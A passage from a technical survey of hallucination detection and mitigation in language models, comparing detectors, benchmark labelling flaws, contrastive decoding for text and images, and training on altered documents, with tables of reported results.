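| Sensitivity classifier | 14 billion parameters | 0.773 | 17,897 |
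| Prompted judge | 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 20,376 |

The likelihood gap can cost as little as 1/47 as much as the judge, but only with the smallest scoring model, where the AUC is 0.717. The sensitivity classifier reaches an AUC of 0.773 with the largest scoring model, but then costs nearly as much as the judge. Bouke warns against quoting the lower cost with the higher AUC.

MiniCheck is more accurate than the sensitivity classifier and needs about 4% as much computation. Even the version of the gap that needs the least computation uses only 40% less than MiniCheck, and it is much less accurate. The gap's main advantage is that it needs no trained verifier.

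Sampling takes more compute because the model has to write several answers, and it doesn't always improve detection. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, but did not include the likelihood gap or keyword perturbation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the perplexity of a single answer gave an average AUC of 0.760 on question answering. With five samples per question, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.737 and semantic entropy 0.625. No type of detector was best for every task and model.

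### When the model answers from memory

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong and colleagues) compares keyword perturbation with other detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. DROP is a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. The first probe follows the design in Aiersilan (2026), *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. SAPLMA is an older probe.

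| Detector | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SAPLMA | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
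| MiniCheck, comparing two answers | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

On ScientistQA, MiniCheck also received both scientists' full profiles, which none of the other detectors had. With that evidence it was the most accurate, especially on the full set, where the model often lacked the necessary facts. Having the alternative answer also helped. When MiniCheck checked only the answer the model had chosen, its AUC on the full set fell from 0.987 to 0.809.

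Without the profiles, keyword perturbation did best on every dataset except GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, where the middle-layer probe and SelfCheckGPT did better. But the comparison favours perturbation, which uses a second candidate answer and a classifier trained on labelled answers, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need no labels. Most of perturbation's lead over the other probes also seems to come from its classifier's use of internal states, since the classifier did nearly as well on the known facts without perturbation.

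### Four types of error

Tong and colleagues explain these differences by dividing hallucinations into four types:

- **Missing knowledge:** the model hasn't learned the answer and guesses. Its guesses tend to vary, so sampling and probes can help, as can a document that contains the missing fact.
- **Wrong knowledge:** the model has learned something false, such as 1988 for the fall of the Berlin Wall. It may repeat the error with confidence, so the best check is outside evidence.
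- **Distraction:** the model knows the facts, but part of the question draws it to the wrong answer, as in the Eric Clapton example. Perturbation suits errors caused by a single phrase, and probes suit those spread over several reasoning steps.
- **Unstable inference:** the model wavers between lines of reasoning and may reach a different answer each time. Sampling and probes can detect this.

They estimated how common each type is using a separate test of the model's knowledge and repeated answers to the same question. The table shows each type's share of the errors. A few errors fit none of the types, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

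| Type of error | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 14.6% | 43.0% | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Wrong knowledge | 0% | 5.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Distraction | 57.0% | 34.7% | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable inference | 26.1% | 15.3% | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |

The explanation fits ScientistQA well, since perturbation does better on the known facts, where distraction is more common. It fits TriviaQA poorly, because perturbation has its highest AUC there (0.949) even though only 11.2% of the errors are distractions. The classifier may be using its other inputs to detect missing or wrong knowledge.

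GSM8K also fits the theory poorly. Distraction is the most common type of error there, but perturbation does relatively badly, perhaps because few of these distractions come from a single phrase. Combining perturbation with other signals raised the AUC on GSM8K to 0.821, higher than any single detector in the comparison. The rules for assigning error types also differed between benchmarks, so each type's share of errors is only a rough guide to which detector to try.

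### How benchmarks inflate detector scores

#### Faulty labels

A detector's score depends on the labels that mark which answers are wrong. Many studies assign these labels using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "1989" and a model writes "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 after weeks of protests." Only one of the model's ten words matches, so the ROUGE score is about 0.18 and the rule labels a correct answer a hallucination.

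Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, replaced these labels with those of a GPT-4o-mini judge, which agreed much better with human reviewers. On one set of questions answered by Mistral 7B, the AUC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a loss of 31%. They report 45.9% because they divide the loss by the lower score. But with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher on average with the judge's labels.

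Because ROUGE penalises long answers, a detector can appear to find errors when it is mostly measuring length. Length does help to identify errors, though, since wrong answers tended to be longer. Even with the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUC of 0.721 with Llama and 0.713 with Mistral, not far below semantic entropy's 0.773 and 0.732. But length doesn't explain the likelihood gap's results on RAGTruth, since length alone reached only about 0.55 in Bouke's comparison.

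#### Answers the model didn't write

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that a simple linear probe, with an average AUC of 0.952, matched or beat twelve more complicated designs. Most of the probe's performance came from a single direction, the difference between the average hidden state for hallucinated answers and the average for factual ones. That direction alone gave an AUC of 0.834, and removing it reduced the probe's performance to chance. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that tracks changes between a model's layers, but it reached an AUC of only 0.578 in Lee, Seo and Lim's test.

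However, the models in this experiment read ready-made true and false answers, as in part of Feng's evaluation. This put detectors designed for a model's own answers at a disadvantage. In a pilot with 817 answers that a model wrote itself, the direction learned from ready-made answers had an AUC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on a model's own answers can do better, as in Li and colleagues' comparison, where SAPLMA averaged 0.810 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B.

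Some test sets allow an even simpler shortcut. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that four of six sets put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUC of 0.98. Their own probe scored 0.96 on the same set, but only 0.62 when the model had to write the answers.

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura applied a counterfactual test to the detector itself. They withheld the question and documents from a probe meant to check answers about financial reports. The probe kept 80.6% of its advantage over the baseline, so it was relying mostly on the answers rather than comparing them with the evidence.

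#### Shortcuts within a benchmark

RAGTruth mixes tasks with very different hallucination rates. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, report that Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of structured data but in only about half of its summaries and answers to questions. Flagging every description of data and nothing else gave an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 to 0.746 for four published detectors.

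Bouke's sensitivity classifier had an AUC of 0.736 to 0.800 within individual tasks, so its overall AUC of 0.773 doesn't come merely from recognising the task.

Training on a benchmark can also produce a detector that works poorly elsewhere. In *SIRIN* (2026), extra training raised the AUCs of a judge with 4 billion parameters from 0.642–0.790 to 0.918–0.935 across the three RAGTruth tasks. But *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that detectors trained this way often get much worse outside their training data, while prompted judges that reason before answering are more consistent. Probes that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on RAGTruth performed close to chance on another dataset.

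### Choosing a detector

The best choice depends on whether the tester has trusted documents and how much access the model allows.

| What the tester has | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Trusted documents and a limited budget | A verifier such as MiniCheck, reading the whole context |
| Trusted documents and a large budget | A prompted judge |
| Trusted documents but no suitable verifier | The likelihood gap, using a small open model |
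| No documents, and only the model's text | MetaQA or SelfCheckGPT |
| No documents, but token probabilities | DINCO, or perplexity if the budget allows only one run |
| No documents, but internal states and labelled answers | A probe, with keyword perturbation if there are two candidate answers |

To find out whether a chatbot used its documents, the tester still has to alter them and ask again. Altering claims and sampling repeatedly both miss errors that a model makes confidently, so finding a document first is worthwhile when such errors would cause serious problems.

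A tester can also combine a detector that uses little compute with one that uses more. Suppose MiniCheck scores every sentence and the judge rechecks the most suspicious tenth. On Bouke's estimates, this would take an average of 717 + 0.1 × 20,376, or about 2,755 billion operations per sentence, which is 14% of the compute needed to judge every sentence. Using the likelihood gap that needs the least compute for the first stage would reduce that total by only another 10% and would probably let more hallucinations through. Bouke suggests such a two-stage check but has not tested one.

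Before relying on any of these detectors, a tester should try it on labelled answers from the system it will check. These answers should vary in length and cover each task.

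## Can comparing two runs during generation reduce hallucination?

The likelihood gap checks a finished answer by comparing two runs of a model. Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison during generation and uses it to choose each token. With text, this can make a model follow a document it would otherwise ignore, which helps only if the document is right. With images, the gains reported for the best-known method come mostly from other changes in how the model chooses tokens.

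### How context-aware decoding works

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive decoding as a comparison between a large language model and a small one, favouring tokens that the large model rated much more highly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, instead compared a model with itself. Their method, context-aware decoding, repeats four steps for every token of an answer:

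1. Run the model on the question, the document and the answer so far, and record the logit (raw score) of every possible next token.
2. Do the same without the document.
3. Subtract each token's logit without the document from its logit with it, and multiply the difference by a weight, α.
4. Add the result to the logit with the document, and choose the next token using the new scores.

As a formula, this is

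score = logit with document + α × (logit with document − logit without document)

A weight of 0 gives ordinary generation.

Suppose a shop's policy allows returns within 45 days, but the model has learned that most shops allow 30. The table shows invented logits for the two numbers and their scores with a weight of 0.5.

| Next token | Logit with the policy | Logit without it | Difference | Score |
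|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.25 |

Ordinary generation favours 30, because its logit is 2.5 and that of 45 is 2.0. But the policy raised the logit of 45 and lowered that of 30, and the contrast amplifies both changes enough to give 45 the higher score. If these were the only possible tokens, the probability of 45 would rise from 38% to 68%. Any weight above 0.2 would make 45 the favourite.

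The method needs no training, but it runs the model twice for every token. It also needs access to the model's logits.

### Results with trustworthy documents

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a question set built with Longpre and colleagues' entity substitution. With a weight of 1, LLaMA 30B's answers matched the substituted name 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. With the original documents, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. The instruction-tuned model FLAN-T5 11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered documents and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals.

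These tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, both with and without the contrast. The gains therefore can't come from a change in the randomness of token selection.

The evidence from summaries is less clear. With LLaMA 30B, a measure of factual consistency rose from 47.7 to 66.4 on one set of news articles. But the model sampled its words at random according to their probabilities, so the contrast may have helped partly by making unlikely words rarer.

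### When the document is wrong or adds nothing

In the shop example, the contrast would still choose 45 if that number were a misprint and the real period were 30 days.

Context-aware decoding can introduce an error even when the document is accurate. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon both without a document and with a passage that named him. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

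One possible reason is that the contrast favors tokens whose logits rise between the two runs. If Gambon's logit were 4.0 in both runs, its score would also be 4.0. If the passage's mention of the first actor raised Harris's logit from −1.0 to 2.0, a weight of 1 would give Harris a score of 5.0, which is higher than Gambon's.

### Adaptive weights

A fixed weight can over-correct when the document and the model's memory agree, and under-correct when they conflict only slightly, as *CoCoA* (2025) explains. Several methods therefore adjust the contrast as the model writes:

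- AdaCAD, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets a new weight for each token. The weight grows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities in the two runs differ.
- CoCoA also takes into account how confident the model is in each run.
- *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) uses the model's attention to predict conflicts for whole sentences.
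- Dynamic Contrastive Decoding, which *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes, handles several documents by giving more influence to those that seem most useful for the next token.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, object that context-aware decoding, AdaCAD and CoCoA all assume that the document is right. Their alternative, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can also move the answer back towards the model's memory. They describe the choice with a single number, τ:

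score = (1 − τ) × logit without document + τ × logit with document

When τ is 0, the model ignores the document, and when τ is 1, it generates normally with the document. Values above 1 exaggerate the document's effect, and a τ of 1.5 is the same as a contrast weight of 0.5. ARR raises τ above 1 when the model's most likely token has a higher probability with the document than without it, and otherwise lowers τ below 1. The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

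In the shop example, the most likely token has a probability of 62% with the policy and 95% without it, and the divergence is about 0.13. ARR therefore sets τ to 0.87, which gives 30 a score of about 2.6 and 45 a score of about 1.7. AdaCAD would also choose 30, because a weight of 0.13 is too small to change which token ranks first. Both methods avoid the error if 45 is a misprint but give the wrong answer if the policy is correct.

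### Testing right and wrong documents separately

To measure this trade-off, Jiang and colleagues first asked each model every question in three wordings without a document. For each model, they kept the questions it got right all three times or wrong all three times, then added a right or wrong document. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right one, with Llama 3 8B first and Qwen2.5 7B second. Each figure comes from 400 questions.

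| Method | Only the document is right | Only the model's memory is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 59.5 / 89.5 | 4.5 / 1.0 | 64.8 / 86.0 |
| Context-aware decoding, weight of 1 | 21.8 / 25.8 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 21.3 / 36.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 / 81.3 | 3.3 / 0.8 | 48.5 / 82.3 |
| CoCoA | 31.3 / 26.5 | 1.0 / 0.3 | 30.0 / 30.8 |
| ARR | 75.0 / 85.8 | 33.3 / 15.8 | 76.8 / 88.3 |

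Context-aware decoding did much worse than greedy decoding even when only the document was right, which is the case it is meant for. Malformed answers seem to explain much of this loss. The contrast also changes the scores of tokens that continue or end an answer. Llama 3 correctly answered "Sudan" to a question about pyramids, but then copied the rest of the sentence from the document. Qwen stopped too early, answering "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming", and Mistral 7B sometimes wrote strings of underscores. Exact matching counts all of these answers as wrong.

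When the document was false but the model's memory was right, greedy decoding answered correctly at most 5.3% of the time across four models, so contrastive decoding could lower accuracy only slightly. ARR raised accuracy to between 15.8% and 33.3%, but still missed at least two-thirds of the answers that the models knew. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions, an ordinary set of questions with correct documents.

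No fixed value of τ handled both kinds of conflict well. When Jiang and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 0.75 with Llama 3, accuracy rose from 2% to 71% on questions where only the document was right, but fell from 92% to 18% on questions where only the model's memory was right.

Tao and Agrawal's method contrasts the runs with and without the document only as a last resort. If the runs largely agree and the model clearly prefers one token without the document, the method uses the logits from the run without it. Otherwise, it generates normally with the document, and contrasts the runs only if the model is still undecided. In tests on 900 questions with three open-weight models, this gave the best balance between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. They found the contrast was rarely needed, which suggests that the important decision is whether to use the document at all.

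For text, contrasting the two runs can make a model rely more on its document. This is most useful for a model that tends to ignore documents its users trust. Many newer models, such as those in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, already follow even a false document most of the time, so increasing their reliance on it would help little and could make their answers worse.

### Visual contrastive decoding

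Leng and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to models that read images. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on the original image and on a copy covered in random noise. It uses the same formula, with the noisy-image run replacing the run without the document. The method is based on the idea that when noise obscures an image, the model will name objects that usually appear in similar scenes. If "chair" stays likely with the noisy image, the model may be relying on those associations rather than on what the image shows.

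Subtracting logits can rank a meaningless token above a sensible one. Suppose a meaningless token has a logit of −8 with the clear image and −20 with the noisy one. With a weight of 1, the difference of 12 is added to −8, giving a score of 4. A sensible token with a logit of 3 in both runs scores only 3.

Visual contrastive decoding therefore adds a plausibility rule that excludes any token whose probability with the clear image is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the most likely token's. The meaningless token is about 60,000 times less likely than the sensible one, so the rule removes it.

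Researchers often test these methods on POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "Yes" for half of them. Another common measure, CHAIR, checks captions for objects that are not in the image.

### What else could explain the gains?

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) attributes the improvements on POPE to a general shift towards answering "Yes" and to the plausibility rule.

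With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of one set of questions about photographs from the standard COCO collection. Visual contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set using images from GQA, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. The method raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The method favours "Yes" because it subtracts the logits from a run with a noisy image, where the model tends to answer "No".

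Yin and colleagues then tried two sham methods that can't correct hallucinations. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the COCO set to 87.6%. Changing "No" to "Yes" whenever the two had similar probabilities raised it to 89.6%, more than visual contrastive decoding did.

The plausibility rule can improve sampled answers without any contrast. In one example, LLaVA is asked whether an image contains a cell phone, and it gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling would therefore sometimes produce the wrong answer. The rule excludes every token with a probability below a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, so the model always answers "No".

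On three sets of GQA questions, sampling with the rule alone produced 57%, 93% and 92% of the improvement that visual contrastive decoding achieved with LLaVA-1.5 7B. The rule accounts for nearly all of the gain on the last two sets, but on the first, the shift towards "Yes" or the contrast itself may also have helped.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the critique to captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (multimodal large language models). The table shows the percentage of 500 captions that mentioned an object not in the image. Self-introspective decoding compares the full run with one that keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

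| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

A difference of one or two points is weak evidence with 500 captions, but greedy decoding had the lowest rate with all three models. It also runs the model only once per token.

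Bendre and colleagues next replaced the contrast with random numbers that had a matching average and spread, and kept the plausibility rule. This should have made the captions worse if the contrast carried useful information about the image, but LLaVA's hallucination rate was 51.4% with random numbers and 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding. In the same test of self-introspective decoding, the rate was 51.5% with random numbers and 51.8% with the original contrast.

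Adding a single constant to the preference for "Yes" on all 9,000 POPE questions also raised LLaVA's accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, higher than with any of the three contrastive methods tested. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant that scored best on these same questions, but this gives it only a small advantage because they tuned just one number on so many questions.

They also looked at questions where LLaVA wrongly answered "Yes". Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "Yes". The size of its push separated wrong "Yes" answers from right ones with an AUC of only 0.523, close to chance. For self-introspective decoding, the AUC was 0.691, so its contrast contained some information about hallucination. It still pushed both groups towards "Yes" on average, but pushed the right answers further.

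### Checking the contrast token by token

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, test the contrast before the plausibility rule or earlier words in a caption can affect the result. Each of their 2,000 main questions has an image and five possible objects, only one of which is present. The measure is

margin = change in the real object's logit − change in the absent object's logit

Each change is the logit in the original run minus the logit in the altered run. A positive margin means the contrast favours the real object. In the shop example, the same calculation gives 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5. With a weight of 0.5, this moves the comparison 1.25 points towards 45, which is enough to put 45 ahead because it started only 0.5 points behind.

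The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose accuracy without a contrast was 71.1%. Instruction contrastive decoding alters the prompt instead of the image, and AvisC alters the model's internal representation of the image.

| Method | Contrast favours the real object | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
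| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

These results support the critics' view of visual contrastive decoding, whose contrast favoured an absent object more often than the real one. Raising the contrast's weight from 1 to 3 lowered accuracy further, to 63.3%. The same change raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2%, as one would expect if its contrast usually favours the real object.

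AvisC also performs better on POPE. It accepted 76.0% of objects that were present, compared with 74.4%, and 7.0% of objects that were absent, compared with 8.1%. A general shift towards "Yes" would have raised both figures. Instruction contrastive decoding is less reliable. Its contrast favoured the real object in only 5.6% of cases with InstructBLIP-Vicuna 13B, while AvisC's did so in at least 92% of cases with all four models tested.

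However, the accuracy figures come from sampled answers. A contrast that only strengthens a model's existing preferences would make sampling more accurate without changing any greedy answer. It would also produce a positive margin whenever the model already preferred the real object. AvisC is the most promising of these methods, but it still needs a comparison with greedy decoding.

### Do newer designs pass these controls?

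Bendre and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with greedy decoding and with changes that contain no information about the image. Yin and colleagues also recommend checking for a shift towards one answer and counting the correct answers that a method makes wrong. Three newer designs avoid some of the older methods' weaknesses, but none has been shown to pass all of these controls.

#### SIRA

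*Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SIRA, which runs the model's early layers once on the unaltered image, then splits the computation into two branches. One continues normally, while the other can no longer draw information directly from the image. SIRA contrasts the two branches' logits using the usual formula. Because the branches share the early layers, generation takes 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as normal, compared with about 2.1 times for visual contrastive decoding.

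SIRA has no plausibility rule, so such a rule can't explain its results. Qin and colleagues also address the shift towards "Yes". On the harder GQA set, LLaVA-1.5 already answered "Yes" 54.1% of the time, and SIRA raised this to 58.3%, but accuracy also rose, from 75.1% to 79.6%.

The baseline makes this result hard to interpret. SIRA uses greedy decoding, but its baseline figures of 75.1% and 54.1% are identical to those Yin and colleagues report for sampling. Their greedy accuracy for the same model and question set is 80.9%, higher than SIRA's. If SIRA's baseline used sampling, the switch to greedy decoding could have hidden a loss of accuracy from extra "Yes" answers.

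On three sets of COCO questions, SIRA's accuracy is 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than Yin and colleagues' figures for greedy decoding, though small differences between separate experiments are weak evidence. SIRA's results on open-ended descriptions look better. In one test with LLaVA, the share of descriptions containing hallucinations fell from 33.7% to 21.6%, while the descriptions covered slightly more of the objects present. But this comparison also needs a baseline that clearly uses greedy decoding, and Qin and colleagues do not report a test with random changes of the same size.

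#### CIPHER

CIPHER, the method in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026), compares runs before generation begins. It uses 25,000 edited images that contradict their original captions. The model processes each edited image with the unchanged caption, and CIPHER subtracts the hidden states from those for the original image. It finds a small set of directions that capture the main differences. When the model writes about a new image, CIPHER removes those directions from the model's hidden states, so generation needs no second run.

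The *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* abstract reports significantly fewer hallucinations with no loss of task performance. It doesn't mention a greedy baseline or a test that removes random directions, so it's unclear whether CIPHER passes the critics' controls. Editing images can also leave visual traces, and CIPHER might learn to remove those traces instead of signs of hallucination. Another control, using images with edits that don't contradict the caption, would help show which it removes.

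#### Attention contrastive decoding

*Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast to attention instead of logits. The method compares how much attention each part of the input receives in the clear-image run and the noisy-image run. If a part receives more attention in the clear-image run, the method multiplies its attention from that run by 1 + α. Otherwise, it does the same multiplication, then subtracts α times the part's noisy-image attention.

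With a weight of 0.5, an image region whose attention is 0.30 in the clear run and 0.20 in the noisy one rises to 0.45. A region with 0.10 in the clear run and 0.25 in the noisy one falls to 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025.

Attention contrastive decoding avoids the damage that subtracting logits can do to the text. With Qwen3-VL 8B, visual contrastive decoding produced malformed output for 12.8% of questions on the POPE benchmark and 69.2% on the MME benchmark. Attention contrastive decoding produced no malformed output, and it doesn't need a plausibility rule.

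The evidence that comparing two runs reduces hallucination is weaker. The main experiments use sampling and have no greedy baseline. Comparison with a run on a noisy image lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing hallucinations from 54.1% to 51.0%. In a separate experiment by Bendre and colleagues, switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered it from 57.4% to 50.0%.

On the hardest POPE questions about COCO images, the method found 87.1% of the objects that were present, up from 72.7%. But the share of its "Yes" answers that were right fell from 83.1% to 74.8%, and overall accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.2%. This is the shift towards "Yes" that Yin and colleagues warned about. Their greedy baseline for the same model and type of question is 83.6%, much higher than either accuracy figure here.

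## Can training on altered evidence reduce hallucination?

Contrastive decoding repeats its comparison for every token. Training on altered documents is done beforehand, so the finished model needs only one run per token. This training is good at making a model follow its documents and decline to answer when they don't contain the answer. Few experiments have measured whether it also reduces false statements, and a model that follows every document will repeat any false claims in them.

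### The basic recipe

This training method pairs one question with several documents, each with its own target answer. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?"

| Document | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Original: a passage listing Ukraine's neighbours | Ukraine |
| Edited: the same passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil |
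| Irrelevant: a passage about an Indian epic | Unanswerable |

Because the question never changes, a model that ignores the document can get only one of the three right.

The edits use Longpre and colleagues' entity substitution, which had already served as a training method. Aharoni and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on real Google queries and added empty documents as a fourth type. The table shows the percentage of correct responses on 1,365 test questions. When the document is irrelevant, the correct response is to decline to answer, which only the last two versions learned to do.

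| Documents used in training | Original | Edited | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
| Original and edited | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| Original, empty and irrelevant | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| All four types | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |

Training on edited passages had a surprisingly large effect on how the model handled irrelevant documents. Without the edited passages, the model still answered most questions paired with an irrelevant document, despite having trained on more than 85,000 examples of declining. A likely reason is that original passages usually agree with what the model has already learned, so it can keep answering from memory unless some passages are edited to contradict that knowledge.

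The full recipe lowered performance on the original documents by only one percentage point. But the test edits came from the same name-swapping procedure as the training edits, so the 85.0% may overstate how well the model handles other kinds of change.

### Teaching small models with few examples

Kehelella and Dutta use edited passages in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They train the student models on only 16 to 256 examples. They compare a student trained only on original passages with one trained on the same number of examples, half of them originals and half edited versions of those originals.

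The scores below are F1 scores averaged over all the training sizes. F1 here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The T5 student has 220 million parameters and the Qwen2.5 student has 1.5 billion.

| Test | T5, originals only | T5, with edits | Qwen2.5, originals only | Qwen2.5, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets used in training | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
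| Three other datasets | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Passages with a substituted answer | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

The edits help slightly in every row, but choosing easier originals might help more. Both students learned from the questions on which the teacher was least certain, and these make poor training examples. In a separate experiment, training on 100 originals from the least certain third produced an F1 of 66.0, while training on 100 from either of the other thirds produced 72 to 73.

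The teacher can also be bad at following documents. The Qwen2.5 teacher scored 76.4 on the original TriviaQA passages but only 32.2 on versions with substituted answers. This is one reason to keep only edits that the teacher follows, as Kehelella and Dutta do. Students generally gained more from these edits than from unchecked ones.

### Preferring the document's answer

Preference training shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to favor the answer that follows an edited document over the answer it would give from memory. In one example, the documents state that the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The model is asked to name the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić,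 and the rejected answer is Charles III.

The method minimises the standard loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new p₁ ÷ old p₁) − log(new p₂ ÷ old p₂)])

Here p₁ is the probability of the preferred answer and p₂ is the probability of the rejected answer. "Old" means before training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose β is 1 and training raises p₁ from 0.20 to 0.60 and lowers p₂ from 0.70 to 0.30. The first ratio is 3 and the second is about 0.43, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

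The next table shows how often four models followed a document with one false fact. The prompting column gives the better result from two prompts that told the model to rely on the document. Plain fine-tuning used only the preferred answers.

| Model | Before training | Prompting | Plain fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
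| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Bi and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning is not enough. But in *DisentQA*, plain fine-tuning raised the score on edited documents by 13 points even without the irrelevant documents, so Bi and colleagues' fine-tuning may just have been too light. Their headline improvement of 280% for Qwen2 is an average of relative gains, the largest of which is a rise from a very low 10.0% to 54.9% on questions with several false facts.

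Their scoring also counts any response that includes the original answer as a failure, even if the model follows the document and mentions the conflict. Newer models may need this training less. GPT-4o followed only 12.1% of these documents, while GPT-5.5 followed nearly all the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, though the two tests differ in many ways.

Some later methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one document that contains enough information to answer it and one that doesn't. With the sufficient document, a right answer scores highest, and a wrong answer scores higher than declining to answer. With the insufficient document, declining earns a reward and answering earns a penalty. Ranking a wrong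 answer above "I don't know" discourages excessive caution, but it's questionable when users can't check the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains on unaltered documents and supplements the usual reward for right answers with a reward for answers that a model judges to be supported by the context. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the extra reward slightly lowered average accuracy on the main question sets and substantially raised the score on FaithEval's counterfactual questions, which were not in the training data. A higher score on these questions means that the model repeated false claims from the passages more often.

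### Learning to search during pretraining

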